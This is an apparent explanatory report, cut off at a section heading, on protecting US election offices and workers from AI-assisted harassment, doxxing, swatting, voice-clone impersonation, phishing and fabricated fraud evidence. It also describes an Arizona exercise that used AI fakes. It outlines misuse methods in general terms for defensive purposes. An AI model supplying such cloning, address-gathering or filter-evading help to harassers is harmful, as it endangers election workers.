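# Protecting Election Offices and Workers from AI-Enabled Harassment and Fabricated Evidence of Fraud

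## How votes are counted and certified, and where generative AI changes the risk

Local offices run elections in the United States. A county clerk, a city registrar or an appointed board hires the poll workers, sends out the ballots, counts them and signs the result, under rules that the state legislature writes. The officer in charge is usually called a *local election official*. Since the 2020 presidential election, which many Americans still wrongly believe was fraudulent, these officials and their staff have faced threats, personal abuse and accusations of rigging, none of which required artificial intelligence. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, speech or video on request, reached the wider public later. It lets one person produce threats, imitation voices, false footage and official-looking demands at almost no cost, while the office that receives them still has to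 deal with them by hand.

The harm that fabricated evidence of fraud can do depends partly on what an election office can show when someone doubts the count, so this section begins with the records that a single ballot leaves.

### One ballot, from check-in to the official result

Most places count votes in roughly the same way, with voters marking paper ballots and a scanner reading them. The Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), based on the survey this federal agency runs after every national election, reports that 86 percent of jurisdictions used scanners in the 2024 general election. The commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) reports that over 98 percent used equipment that marks a paper ballot or leaves a paper record fit for auditing.

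Election offices start keeping records before voters arrive. Staff note how many blank ballots the printer delivered and when. Some officials then close their offices to outsiders for weeks and do their own cleaning to keep janitors away from the ballots, according to *All about the 'chain of custody,' the process that keeps elections secure* (2026), an explainer from Votebeat, a nonprofit newsroom that covers elections. When workers take a voting machine out of storage, they write down its serial number and condition. In Michigan, the pollbook, which is the precinct's list of voters, also records the number on the machine's locking seal, a sort of heavy zip tie. On election morning, poll workers compare that number with the one on the machine.

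Entries like these make up the *chain of custody*, the signed record of who held ballots and equipment, where and when. The record continues until the ballots are archived. Adding an entry usually requires two people, in many states one from each major party. The rules vary a good deal by state. In Arizona, according to Verified Voting's *The Election Chain of Custody Blueprint* (2026), local authorities may mail sealed packages of ballots to the precincts, where an inspector signs a receipt. In South Carolina, the state election commission keeps custody from printing until the ballots reach the county boards.

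At check-in, a poll worker finds the voter in the pollbook, confirms eligibility, marks the pollbook to record that the person took part, and hands over a ballot. A voter whose name is missing, or to whom the office has already mailed a ballot, gets a provisional ballot, which staff set aside until they have looked into the case. When the polls close, workers check that the ballots cast, spoiled and left over add up to the number of pre-printed ballots the office sent to that location. The Election Assistance Commission's *Guide to the Canvass* calls for this check at every polling place.

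About 30 percent of voters in 2024 voted by mail. They return their ballots by post or drop box, and staff check each envelope for faults, such as a missing or mismatched signature, before accepting the ballot for counting. The office should log who empties each drop box, when, how many ballots they remove, and the seal numbers. Kentucky requires the county clerk and a board member of a different party to empty each box together at least once every business day. Washington's rule calls for a team of two, who also check the seal and the log.

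The scanner may be in the polling place or in a central counting room, where workers bring the sealed ballots. Depending on the manufacturer, it saves either a picture of each ballot with a text record of the votes, or a single file, often a spreadsheet, with its readings of many ballots (Votebeat, 2022). This electronic record of how the voting system read each ballot is called the *cast vote record*. There is usually one for each sheet of paper, according to the federal standards agency NIST's *Cast Vote Records Common Data Format Specification Version 1* (2020), and the election result comes from adding them up. A cast vote record can show the precinct, the machine and whether the voter chose too many candidates. Jurisdictions don't share a common format, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Implications of Making Ballot Images and Cast Vote Records Public*, so files from different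 counties may look very different.

Election-night totals are unofficial. They leave out provisional ballots and, in states that accept them, late-arriving mail ballots. Workers reseal the counted ballots and lock them in storage that a few officials control. Officials must store ballots and records from any election with a federal contest for at least 22 months.

Election offices then conduct the *canvass*, the official review after election day that reconciles and totals the votes. Much of this work is *ballot reconciliation*, which means checking that the number of ballots counted matches the number of voters recorded as voting, and explaining any difference. Suppose the pollbook in one precinct shows 412 voters but the scanner counted 411 ballots. One innocent explanation is that a voter checked in but left because the line was too long. If a poll worker noted this on the incident sheet,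 the office can resolve the discrepancy immediately. Otherwise, the county has an unexplained gap of one ballot, which is harmless to the result but useful to anyone who wants to allege fraud. Staff reconcile each precinct separately because a countywide total can balance even when some voters received the wrong ballot.

Office staff assemble the paperwork, and a canvass board examines it and rules on doubtful ballots. In Weld County, Colorado, the board consists of the clerk, Carly Koppes, and two people from each major party. Koppes says in *Helping America Vote* (2025), a handbook that the National Conference of State Legislatures prepared with the Election Assistance Commission, that she gives them "the good, the bad and the ugly". Colorado also requires a risk-limiting audit, a hand check of randomly drawn paper ballots, before the board votes. More than 57 percent of states and territories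 reported a separate audit of the reconciliation for 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Election Administration and Voting Survey (EAVS)* (2025), which also warns that some of the survey's data are incomplete or wrong.

*Certification* is a board or officer's formal declaration that the canvassed results are official. States differ widely in who certifies local results. In Maine the municipal clerk files attested returns with the secretary of state within two business days, and in Delaware the Superior Court in each county conducts the canvass and draws up the certificates, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Guide to Election Certification*. Alaska gives local officials only until the day after the election to finish the canvass, while California allows them 38 days. A state officer or board then combines the local results and certifies the winners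 of state and federal races. In Florida this is done by the governor and two cabinet members, and in Texas, for most offices, by the governor. Certificates for congressional seats go to the House and Senate. Certifying is a mandatory legal duty, as Protect Democracy's *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026) explains, but dozens of local officials have refused or threatened to refuse since 2020.

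The chain of custody does break, usually by accident. In one Michigan city, people who did not work in elections entered an office that held voted ballots, and as a result the certified results left out 37 ballots. A California county found uncounted ballots in a drop box after an election and introduced a new locking procedure, which Verified Voting cites as an example of officials repairing their own rules. It is therefore reasonable for a sceptical voter to ask to see the logs. These real lapses also lend some plausibility to forged ones, which can look much the same.

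### Thousands of offices, most of them small

Sources differ on how many offices do this work. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts more than 8,000 jurisdictions. An older tally, in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most Election Jurisdictions Have Small Populations* (2013), came to 10,072, of which 3,140 were counties and the rest townships in seven Midwestern and New England states. The federal survey for 2024 covers 6,461. Estimates of the number of counties vary little between sources, so the totals differ mostly because of how each source treats townships.

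Counties have the main responsibility for running elections in 36 states, according to the National Association of Counties (2025). Within the county or town, a single officer is usually in charge in 26 states and a board in eight. In the other 16, two or more officers share the work. In Alabama, the sheriff, the probate judge, the circuit court clerk and a board of registrars all take part.

Most local election offices are small. Three quarters of local election officials together serve 8 percent of the country's voters, while the 8 percent of officials in the largest jurisdictions serve three quarters of voters. Los Angeles County has more than 5.8 million registered voters, and the smallest jurisdictions have fewer than 100.

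Gronke, Manson and colleagues (2025) surveyed local election officials in 2024 for *Today's Election Administration Landscape*, and 659 responded, about one in five of those approached. In smaller offices, the official spends around four hours a week on elections in quiet periods and around 20 during an election period. In the smallest, election work peaks at nine times its normal level, and the official's main job for the rest of the year is recording deeds and titles. The typical respondent was a woman in her mid-fifties earning a little over $50,000.

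Dispersal improves security because an attacker has no single point of entry through which to corrupt a national result. It also leaves each office to respond to false claims on its own. A township clerk who has to answer a false story about the township's ballots may have no press officer or in-house lawyer.

### What a cheap fake costs an office

Generative AI can now produce a convincing false video of a ballot warehouse, or a hundred differently worded letters, from a few typed sentences. Some years ago, the video would have needed actors or an editor, and somebody would have had to write the letters. Responding has not become easier at nearly the same rate. Suppose a clip appears two days after the election that seems to show a worker tipping ballots into a skip. The clerk has to work out which building it is meant to show, pull the custody log for that site, check the seal numbers against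 the containers, ask whoever was on shift, and write a statement that a reporter can use. This work falls during the canvass, which has a legal deadline. If a second clip names a different building, the clerk has to repeat most of the work.

The evidence is stronger for one side of this comparison than the other. Surveys document the hours that officials work and some of what takes up that time. That a fake costs almost nothing to make is an inference from what the tools can plainly do, and it leaves out the effort of getting anybody to watch the result. Election officials are also starting to use AI for some tasks, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Software can draft the clerk's statement or search a mailbox, which narrows the gap somewhat,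 but a person still has to go to the store room to read a seal.

Generative AI adds pressure on an election office's staff and their working time in four areas: workers, messages, evidence and paperwork. An image generator cannot alter paper ballots, seals or signed logs, and a fake video changes no votes.

Protecting workers comes first because the rest depends on them. Someone has to read each threatening message, save it, decide whether it is serious and perhaps call the police. An abuser with a text generator can send many messages that do not look alike. Norden says officials have increasingly faced threats of violence because of false election claims, some of them now supported by AI.

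Messages matter because election offices have to instruct people who work elsewhere. The 2024 election had 772,433 poll workers at 95,815 voting locations, an average of about 120 workers per jurisdiction. A cloned voice telling a few of them to report to the wrong school would do damage within the hour. The defence is to call back on a known number, which takes staff time for every doubtful message, including the genuine ones.

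False evidence of fraud can be a video, a recording or a document, and documents deserve as much attention as video. Genuine cast vote records, for example, are often plain spreadsheets with no common format, so an outsider who receives a forged one has little to compare it with.

Paperwork is the most delicate of the four, because most of it is lawful and much of it comes from citizens with honest questions. A public records request is a legal demand that an office disclose documents it holds, and a bulk voter challenge disputes the eligibility of many registered voters at once. In the survey by Gronke and colleagues, 72 percent of officials said that a small subset of records requests takes up a disproportionate share of their time. That figure does not measure how many requests AI helped to write. If a clerk in a small office has four hours a week for ordinary election work, a request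 that needs eight hours of searching and redaction uses up two weeks of that time.

In the same survey, officials in the largest jurisdictions were nearly three times as likely as those in the smallest to call misinformation a serious problem, and those in the smallest were five times as likely as those in the largest to say it was not a problem. This pattern would make sense if people who spread false claims target places with more votes and media coverage. Generative AI could change this by making it easy to adapt one campaign to name every township in a state, but this is a conjecture about what attackers will choose to do.

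### The forecasts for 2024 and what happened

Worry about AI and elections peaked before the last presidential election. In October 2023, a Brennan Center brief on AI-generated threats to election systems and staff advised offices and vendors to adopt the security practices that experts had been urging for more than a decade. Others made much more dire predictions of AI-assisted disinformation on a vast scale and attacks on election infrastructure.

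The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* concluded afterwards that those worst cases "did not come to pass", though there were smaller incidents. Voters in the New Hampshire primary received robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. Russian operatives made fake videos of Kamala Harris, and a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Russia helped produce fabricated videos, one of which falsely accused Tim Walz of assault. The Brennan Center reported no direct, quantifiable effect on any election outcome in the United States or the other countries it looked at. Gronke and colleagues, writing from the officials' side, called 2024 "relatively uneventful" compared with earlier elections.

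This is good evidence against the strongest forecasts but weaker evidence about the risk to election offices, because the American fakes that the Brennan Center described imitated or smeared candidates, and none imitated a county clerk or a ballot room. Election outcomes are also a poor measure of the burden on offices, since an office can lose weeks to false alarms and still certify the right winner on time. The Brennan Center expected the effects to grow in later elections as the fakes improved.

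## Protecting election workers from threats, doxxing and swatting

In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 32 percent of respondents said that people had threatened, harassed or abused them because of their work, compared with 38 percent in 2025. The Brennan Center emailed 8,760 local election officials between January 27 and February 26, and 834 replied.

The questionnaire defined abuse as demeaning or offensive comments and gestures. It defined harassment as persistent, uninvited behaviour that causes distress or fear, such as stalking, and a threat as an explicit or implied intention to harm someone. Fourteen percent of officials had received a threat. Of those, 65 percent had received one in person, most commonly at the office, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026).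 About one in eleven of all officials surveyed had therefore been threatened in person.

Fewer than one in ten of the invited officials replied, which limits what the figures can show. The stated margin of error, three percentage points, covers only chance, not any real difference between the officials who replied and those who didn't. Officials who have had a bad experience may be more likely to fill in a survey about it, or less likely to trust a link in an unexpected email. If 20 percent of the non-respondents had met with such treatment, the true share would be about 21 percent, and if 45 percent had, it would be about 44. The researchers weighted the replies by region and size of jurisdiction, but that can't correct for differences between clerks in similar counties.

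The fall from 38 to 32 percent is larger than chance would usually produce, and the low response rate probably biased both years similarly. But offices may not have become safer, because officials who resign after threats drop out of the next survey, which lowers the figure even if people's behavior hasn't changed.

The Committee for Safe and Secure Elections (CSSE), a group of election officials and police, summarized the same survey in *Local Election Official Survey Shows We Have More Work to Do* (2026). The summary gives the 2026 figure as 38 percent near the top and 32 percent further down, but 38 percent is the 2025 figure.

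The 2024 academic survey by Gronke and colleagues is an independent check with about twice the response rate. Over a third of respondents reported personal harassment and over half reported insults. In the largest jurisdictions, seven in ten reported harassment. Both surveys count a township clerk and the head of a big-city office as one official each, but large offices serve most of the country's voters, so the share of voters whose election chief has faced harassment is probably well above a third.

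### What AI has added so far

The largest known campaign of threats against election offices in 2026 came by mail. In October, election offices in Louisiana and Oklahoma evacuated after receiving letters containing white powder. Early reports, such as Votebeat's *More than 100 suspicious letters sent to election officials* (2026), put the number of letters at over 100. MPR News' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026) reports that by election day the FBI had linked more than 700 mailings since 2024 to what it believed was a single sender. The powders tested in laboratories were yeast or flour. Prosecutors charged an Oklahoma City man, who has not yet stood trial, with conveying a hoax and mailing threatening communications. Nothing in the reported evidence involves AI, and one person had apparently reached officials in every state by mail.

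Generative AI could make such campaigns worse in four ways. It can write large numbers of differently worded messages, many of which will get past a filter that blocks repeated wording. It can easily personalise each message with the clerk's street, church or children. Image generators can use a staff photograph to put a worker's face into a sexual scene or a picture of her own murder. Finally, AI assistants that search the web can quickly gather details that were always public but scattered, such as a property record, a race result and a relative's social media page. Scattering used to give ordinary people some protection, because few strangers would spend an evening collecting the details.

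Current tools can easily do all of this, but public cases of anyone using them against a named election worker are hard to find. In May 2024 Attorney General Merrick Garland said that advanced technologies, including AI, were "supercharging" threats to election workers. *DOJ says AI-assisted threats to election workers increasing* (Krausz, 2024) reported the remark and the total number of prosecutions, but not how many involved AI. The Justice Department's archived *Election Threats* page lists 20 cases up to October 2024 and describes none of them as involving AI. The absence of AI cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the defendants were reacting to the 2020 election, before these tools were widely used. *Nonsexual deepfake images should have real consequences under Georgia law* (Rhone, 2026) described the nearest documented case, an apparently AI-made image of Bianca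 Motley Broom, the mayor of College Park, Georgia, that circulated on social media.

In the Brennan Center survey, 63 percent of officials were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, though this figure measures worry, not incidents. The FBI's October 15 notice on threats to election workers listed phone calls, emails, social media posts and in-person statements, but did not mention AI (FBI, 2026). According to DiMolfetta (2026), a federal election security centre reported limited threats on election day, although a bomb threat briefly forced voters at one Ohio polling place to vote outdoors.

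There may be more cases of AI-enabled harassment than the few that are known. A clerk who opens a nasty email usually can't tell whether software wrote it and has no reason to ask, and a worker who finds a fake sexual image of herself may tell nobody. *Election officials continue to face threats, harassment ahead of November* (Romero, 2024) quotes Norden of the Brennan Center describing AI as potentially "a change in the degree" of what election workers had already seen. That seems about right on the evidence so far, so an office that can handle ordinary threats well already has most of what it needs against AI-assisted ones.

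### Removing home addresses

Both doxxing and swatting depend on a home address. To reduce exposure, an office can use a quiet month to search for each permanent worker's name, first with a search engine and then with an AI assistant that can browse the web, because an attacker may use either. The results will often include property records, old posts and entries from data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal details. The worker, or someone acting for her, then asks each broker to delete her entry.

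The main choice is whether to file data-broker removal requests by hand, which is free but takes staff time, or to use a commercial removal service, which charges a fee for each person. Time is the harder constraint in small offices. A Brennan Center lawyer testified on an Oregon bill that officials lacked the time and staff to make repeated calls and requests to data brokers. A county that can't cover everyone could begin with the chief official and the staff whose names appear on press statements. Brokers buy fresh data, so an address can reappear after a few months if the office searches only once.

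Offices should also review what they publish about their staff. In July 2024 a masked man walked into the elections building in King County, Washington, filmed the staff and put the video on YouTube with some of their names, email addresses and phone numbers. Romero reports that dozens of calls and emails followed. Requests to data brokers would not have prevented this. Publishing a shared mailbox and a switchboard number instead of individual contact details would have spread the calls and kept workers' direct lines from strangers. The names of the responsible officers should stay public, because voters are entitled to know who runs their elections.

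### Address-confidentiality laws

Many states run address-confidentiality programmes, which keep the voter registration details of people at risk out of public view. Survivors of domestic violence, judges and corrections officers commonly qualify. NCSL's *As 2024 Campaigns Begin States Confront Threats to Election Workers* reports that California and Oregon extended their programmes to election workers in 2022. According to Brookings, California's law covers employees and contractors of public bodies.

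States differ on when election workers become eligible for privacy protection. In Arizona, public officials, including election workers, can have personal information removed from public records if they believe their life or safety is in danger. Washington opened its programme in 2024 to election officials who have suffered harassment, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker* of laws on election officials, which the consumer advocacy group partly updated in May 2026. An Arizona worker can therefore apply because of a reasonable fear, while a Washington worker may have to wait until they have been harassed. By then their address may already have spread, and no state programme can retrieve the copies people have saved.

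Secrecy also makes public oversight harder. Voters may want to check that an elected clerk lives in the county. To allow for this, Virginia's April 2026 restrictions on publishing officials' details left other ways to verify residence, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, which covers laws on public officials generally. California's 2022 law also ended the requirement to post the names of precinct board members. That protects temporary workers who never expected attention, but sceptical citizens can less easily see who staffed a precinct. An office could partly address this by publishing the number of board members from each party at every precinct, without their names.

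The most common problem is that eligible people never apply. The officials in the Oregon testimony lacked the resources to find out whether they qualified. Giving workers a completed form with their hiring papers would remove most of that difficulty.

### Taking in, saving and sorting threats

Threats reach an election office through reception, voicemail, personal phones, social media and the post. If everyone reports anything that frightens them to one mailbox or named person, patterns become easier to see. Three workers who each receive one odd call may think nothing of it, but a person who sees all three reports may notice the same number. Collecting reports is more useful when harassers use AI to word each message differently, because the messages may still share a sender, a time of day or a web address.

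A large office can assign a security officer to receive threat reports. In a township, the job will fall to the clerk, or to someone in the sheriff's office or the county's IT department if the clerk can arrange it. The work involves reading a great deal of abuse, so it should rotate among staff, with a deputy to cover holidays. The intake point isn't working if staff still forward threats to whichever colleague they prefer.

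Staff should save the evidence of a threat first, and they need not spend time establishing whether AI produced it. The Justice Department advised people to keep the original communications, along with screenshots and audio or video recordings, whether or not AI had produced them. Staff should keep a threatening email itself, not just a printout, because the original contains routing data that can help investigators trace the sender. They should also save voicemails as audio files, and capture a post with its web address and the time before asking the platform to remove it.

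Staff who receive suspicious mail should put it down, leave the room and call for help. After laboratory tests confirmed traces of fentanyl in a letter to King County in 2023, the county adopted new protocols and stocked naloxone, a spray that reverses opioid overdoses. Adams County, Colorado, changed how it opens mail. Physical evidence can be important later. In the powder case, investigators took fingerprints from a letter addressed to the FBI director and obtained video of the suspect's car at postal sites in three cities.

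Next, someone has to decide which messages need action. Any call or message suggesting that violence is about to happen, such as a caller saying he is outside with a gun, is a matter for 911. Even a vague threat to hurt a particular worker should go to police the same day. A published home address calls for a removal request and a warning to the worker's household and the local police. A fake image calls for a removal request and a conversation with the person shown. Insults go in the log without a reply. Angry questions about the count deserve an ordinary answer, since many come from worried voters who don't intend to hurt anyone.

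Details that help with the decision include a named target, a place, a date, access to weapons, and signs that the messages are escalating. AI has made two older clues less reliable. A message that mentions a worker's street once suggested that the sender had spent time researching her, but software may now have found it in a minute. A large number of messages once suggested many senders, but 200 messages may now come from one person. An office should still act on a message that includes a worker's street address, because the sender knows where she lives.

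If an office refers every rude email to the police, they may stop treating its calls as urgent. But a clerk who has grown used to abuse may log a real warning and not report it. Gronke and colleagues found that 30 percent of officials had reduced their contact with the public in response to threats and harassment, and 42 percent had changed policies or procedures. Some of that is sensible caution, but closing a counter makes it harder for voters with doubts to get an honest answer in person.

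### Swatting, reporting and support

In a swatting attack, somebody falsely reports a shooting or hostage-taking at the victim's home, and armed officers arrive expecting violence. These hoaxes can kill because neither the officers nor the victim knows what is happening. The Justice Department said swatters had targeted a number of election workers in recent years.

An election office or worker can ask the local emergency call centre to attach a note to the worker's address saying that the resident works in elections and may be the target of a hoax, and giving her phone number. Officers will still go to the address, since the emergency could be real, but the dispatcher can ring the house and the officers can approach knowing that the call may be a hoax.

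Workers often live outside the county that employs them, so one office may have to deal with several call centres. The list of home addresses would help an attacker if it leaked, so only one or two people should hold it. A small office can register everyone, while a large one may register only the director, the deputy and anybody whose name has appeared in a false story. The office should also register its own building and the counting centre. A worker can test the arrangement by asking the call centre to read the note back. If the dispatcher can't find it, or it gives an old address, the registration won't protect the worker.

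One in five officials in the Brennan Center survey described themselves as "not at all prepared" for swatting, and one in seven for a bomb threat, according to CSSE. The group recommends that officials and police meet, share information, agree on roles, plan and practise. It calls this a proven framework because the 2024 election went smoothly despite hundreds of bomb threats. That reasoning is weak, since the threats might have caused little harm anyway, and CSSE doesn't compare places that practised with places that didn't. The case for preparing is common sense, because someone has to decide within minutes whether to evacuate and who guards the ballots.

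Police officers near a polling place can frighten some voters away. Federal law forbids federal officials to send armed men to the polls unless there is a violent threat (Spotlight PA, 2026). State rules on local police vary, and CSSE publishes a pocket guide to the law for each state. In the 2026 survey, 80 percent of officials planned to coordinate with law enforcement.

Election offices and workers can report threats to local police and to the FBI, through a field office or its online tip form. The FBI asks for screenshots, names, dates and locations. It counts volunteers, contractors and vendors as election workers, along with officials and staff. A report should produce a case number and the name of someone to call. If it doesn't, the office should try a second agency, such as the state police or the state attorney general.

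Some officials now have another reason to worry about reporting to federal agencies. *The Trump administration's threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes court filings in which officials said they were anxious about federal pressure, including visits by agents who urged them to set aside ballots. In the Brennan Center survey, 45 percent of respondents were concerned about politically motivated investigations of election officials. Some of these officials may understandably hesitate to call the FBI about a threat, although nobody seems to have measured whether they do. A clerk with such doubts can report to the sheriff first, but federal investigators have powers that a sheriff lacks when threats cross state lines by mail, phone or email.

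The targeted worker will need help in the meantime. Useful measures include time off, an escort to the car, a desk away from the public counter, counselling, and a colleague to handle their phone and inbox. If the threat names the worker's home, the family may need somewhere else to stay. Josh Zygielbaum, the clerk of Adams County, told Romero that he had worn a bulletproof vest to work every day since the 2020 election, which suggests how much officials may be dealing with on their own.

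When a worker is targeted with fake images, a colleague she trusts should search for copies and file the removal requests so that she doesn't have to. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The employer can state in writing that the picture is false, which may help with relatives and neighbours. The target should decide whether the office says anything in public, since a statement can bring a fake to people who would never have seen it.

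Officials' access to money for home security often depends on whether they were elected. A 2026 Tennessee law lets candidates and officeholders spend up to $12,000 a year of campaign funds on residential security, and several other states have similar rules. About half of local election officials are appointed or hired, so many have no campaign fund. Hawaii's new two-year pilot may suit them better. It lets public employers seek restraining orders on behalf of certain harassed employees, who then don't have to bring the case themselves. Without this kind of help, people leave and the office loses their knowledge.

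### Abuse, true threats and prosecution

Most abuse of election workers is legal. Americans may call a clerk a traitor or a crook and say that she deserves to rot in jail. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a young man who had told a rally that if the army gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The justices regarded this as crude political exaggeration. The law does punish "true threats", which the Court described in *Virginia v. Black* (2003) as serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker doesn't have to mean to carry the violence out.

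Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that the speaker knew there was a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway. "Somebody ought to hang you" will usually be lawful, but "I know when you leave the office, and I'll be there on Friday" may well not be, even though it never mentions violence. The rest of the correspondence could decide whether such a message is unlawful, which is another reason to keep the mild messages along with the alarming one.

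AI may complicate the question of recklessness. A defendant could argue that the software wrote something harsher than he had asked for, and that he sent it unread. But a saved request for a message that would terrify a named clerk would be strong evidence of what he knew. A picture of a worker's murder is also a difficult case, because an image can be horrifying without expressing any intention. Rhone argues in the column that Georgia should widen its laws because victims of non-sexual fakes have too few remedies. Victims of false accusations can also sue for defamation. Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, two former Georgia election workers, won a $148 million judgment against Rudy Giuliani over his false claims about them, but only after threats had driven both from election work.

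Federal law prohibits intimidating people to discourage them from serving as election officials, or to punish them for having served, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Election Worker Safety and Privacy* (2024). Prosecutors can also use general laws against threats sent across state lines. In June 2021 the Justice Department set up an Election Threats Task Force, which brought together prosecutors, the FBI and postal inspectors. The task force had reported 14 cases and nine convictions by August 2023, and 17 prosecutions and 13 convictions by May 2024.

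In October 2024 the department listed 20 cases. Twelve had ended in a sentence, including ten prison terms of 30 days to three and a half years. Two more defendants had pleaded guilty and were awaiting sentencing. The list omits a defendant whom a jury acquitted. At least six of the 20 cases concerned candidates, party staff or elected officials rather than people who run elections, so the total overstates the number of prosecutions for threats against election workers.

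These numbers are tiny compared with what the surveys imply. If 14 percent of the 8,760 officials on the Brennan Center's mailing list had received threats, over 1,200 people would have been threatened. Many of those threats would not meet the legal test, and state prosecutors bring cases too, but even a quarter of that figure would far exceed the federal caseload. Federal cases are also slow. Someone who threatened a Michigan official after the 2020 election was not sentenced until January 2024, and the sentence was 30 days. Prosecution can stop a particular offender, but an office can't rely on it for protection during an election.

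In May 2024 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced that prosecutors would seek longer sentences when offenders used AI to make threats more dangerous. Krausz reports that the sentencing guidelines allow increases for "sophisticated means or a special skill", and let judges go above the usual range when no listed increase applies. The first option looks hard to apply to AI, because a defence lawyer can argue that typing a request into a chatbot takes no skill. The second gives prosecutors more room, since they could point to the number of people the offender frightened. None of the 20 listed cases tested either argument.

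It is unclear whether the Justice Department's Election Threats Task Force still operates. The department has archived the task force's web page, which was last updated in May 2025. Democratic senators had already written to ask about its "status and future plans", according to Route Fifty's *Democrats push Justice Department to keep Election Threats Task Force amid rollbacks* (2025). Most lawyers in the Public Integrity Section, which led the task force, have since been dismissed, according to a report by the news site NOTUS, reproduced in beSpacific's *DOJ Hasn’t Taken Its Usual Steps to Protect 2026 Election*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026) reported in April that the department had also closed its central election command post, ended mandatory election-law training for prosecutors and restricted threat briefings for state officials.

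The department told reporters that election work remained a priority and that election officers in each federal district would handle complaints, according to Hoodline (2026). The powder arrest, on the eve of the midterms, shows that federal agents still pursue large cases. A clerk who receives a single threatening voicemail can be less sure who will take the case, and should find out the name of the district's election officer well before polling day.

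States have filled part of the gap. The Movement Advancement Project's *Laws Protecting Election Officials Against Threats* (2026) counts 19 states, plus the District of Columbia, that have passed explicit protections since 2020. Public Citizen's list of bills enacted since January 2022 covers 23 states, adding Alabama, Arizona, Hawaii and North Dakota. Workers elsewhere also have some protection, because general laws on threats apply everywhere and several other states, including Georgia, Illinois and Pennsylvania, had older laws against threatening election officers.

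The new laws vary in what they punish. Wisconsin made it a felony to assault an election worker, and a misdemeanour to publish a worker's personal details while knowing that this could lead to harm. Oregon's 2022 law created a doxxing offence. Oklahoma's 2023 law mainly covered disturbances at or on the way to polling places, but in May 2026 the state made it a crime to publish certain officials' personal details when this causes a reasonable fear of death or serious injury. Conditions about knowledge or fear distinguish criminals from reporters and from citizens who post a public record to make a point about a clerk.

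Whether a law protects an election worker can depend as much on when the harassment happens as on what was done. The Campaign Legal Center's *States Should Protect Everyday Americans Who Safeguard Our Democracy* explains that some older laws apply only on election day. Newer ones tend to also cover the weeks afterwards. Public Citizen similarly criticizes laws that cover interference with the running of an election but leave out later retaliation. A worker threatened in January, long after the county has certified the result, may have to rely on the state's general law.

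## Checking calls, emails and websites that may be impersonated

Impersonated messages are usually harder for staff to recognise than threats because they look like ordinary work, such as a call from the state about opening hours or an invoice from the firm that services the scanners. The sender generally wants to get a password, change how a polling place operates, or send voters to the wrong place.

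### How the imitations work

An attacker can clone a voice by giving a program a recording of it and typing the words it should speak. Lyngaas reported for CNN in 2025 that the tools needed less than 15 seconds of audio (*Why fake AI calls impersonating US officials are ‘the new normal’*). Most clerks have spoken for longer than that at a county meeting with a video online. Callers can also falsify the number shown on the phone's screen.

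Little-known officials are easier to imitate. Almost everyone knows how a president sounds. *‘What a bunch of malarkey’* (Swenson and Weissert, 2024) reports that robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached New Hampshire voters on a Sunday in January 2024, and that the state attorney general's office was investigating by Monday. Election officials are so obscure that people may not notice when something is off, according to a Politico article excerpted on Election Law Blog. For example, a poll worker who has heard the clerk speak only once, at a training evening, has little to compare a call with.

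*The ASD AI Election Security Handbook* (Gorman and Levine, 2024) explains that language models let foreign attackers write emails in English without the mistakes that used to give them away. One example is an email that seems to come from a state election official and directs a local official to a malicious link. Such a link often opens a copy of a login page that sends whatever the official types to the attacker.

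Attackers impersonated trusted contacts for years without AI. In 2016 Russian military intelligence posed as an e-voting vendor and emailed more than 100 American election officials Word documents containing malicious software, according to *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the Brennan Center and two partners. In March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, the FBI warned election officials about fake invoices meant to steal their logins, according to *FBI Releases PIN on Phishing Campaign against U.S. Election Officials* (2022) from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

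A lookalike website copies an election office's pages under a similar address, perhaps one ending in .com instead of .gov. Software can now read the real site's code and produce scores of copies. A copy may list the wrong polling place, post false results or collect personal details. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes texts that tell people they aren't registered to vote and link to a fake state registration page. The scammers want identities to sell or use, but victims may also wrongly believe they have registered.

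### The Arizona exercise

On December 15 and 16, 2023, the Arizona secretary of state's office and its partners, including the Brennan Center, tried these methods on the people who would have to deal with them. Participants came from 14 of the state's 15 counties, and most worked in ten teams of eight to ten, each running a fictional county. Each team's budget was too small to buy all the protections on offer, which included anti-phishing training, backup phone lines and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

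Emails and texts that seemed to come from the state's election security office then asked for county logins. An imitation of a state official's voice told offices to keep the polls open because of a court order that did not exist. The organisers also made fake videos of the secretary of state from material on his own social media account. They used free or cheap tools that required no special skill.

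Most participants did not learn until the end of the second day that AI had produced any of this. By then many were asking callers for credentials, and some had set up group chats with the secretary of state's office and the police to check what they were hearing. It is encouraging that they developed these habits themselves within two days. But they knew they were at a security exercise, and a poll worker on a real election day has much less reason to be suspicious. The exercise also cannot show that anti-phishing training works, because the organisers removed the phishing attack for any team that had bought the training.

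The group chats also need some care. In June 2026 the FBI and CISA updated a warning about Russian intelligence operatives who pose as customer support for messaging apps and steal users' verification codes (Jamison, 2026, *FBI, CISA Issue Alert on Russian Phishing Campaign Targeting Messaging App Users*). Anyone who takes over one member's account can read the chat and confirm a false order in it.

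### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

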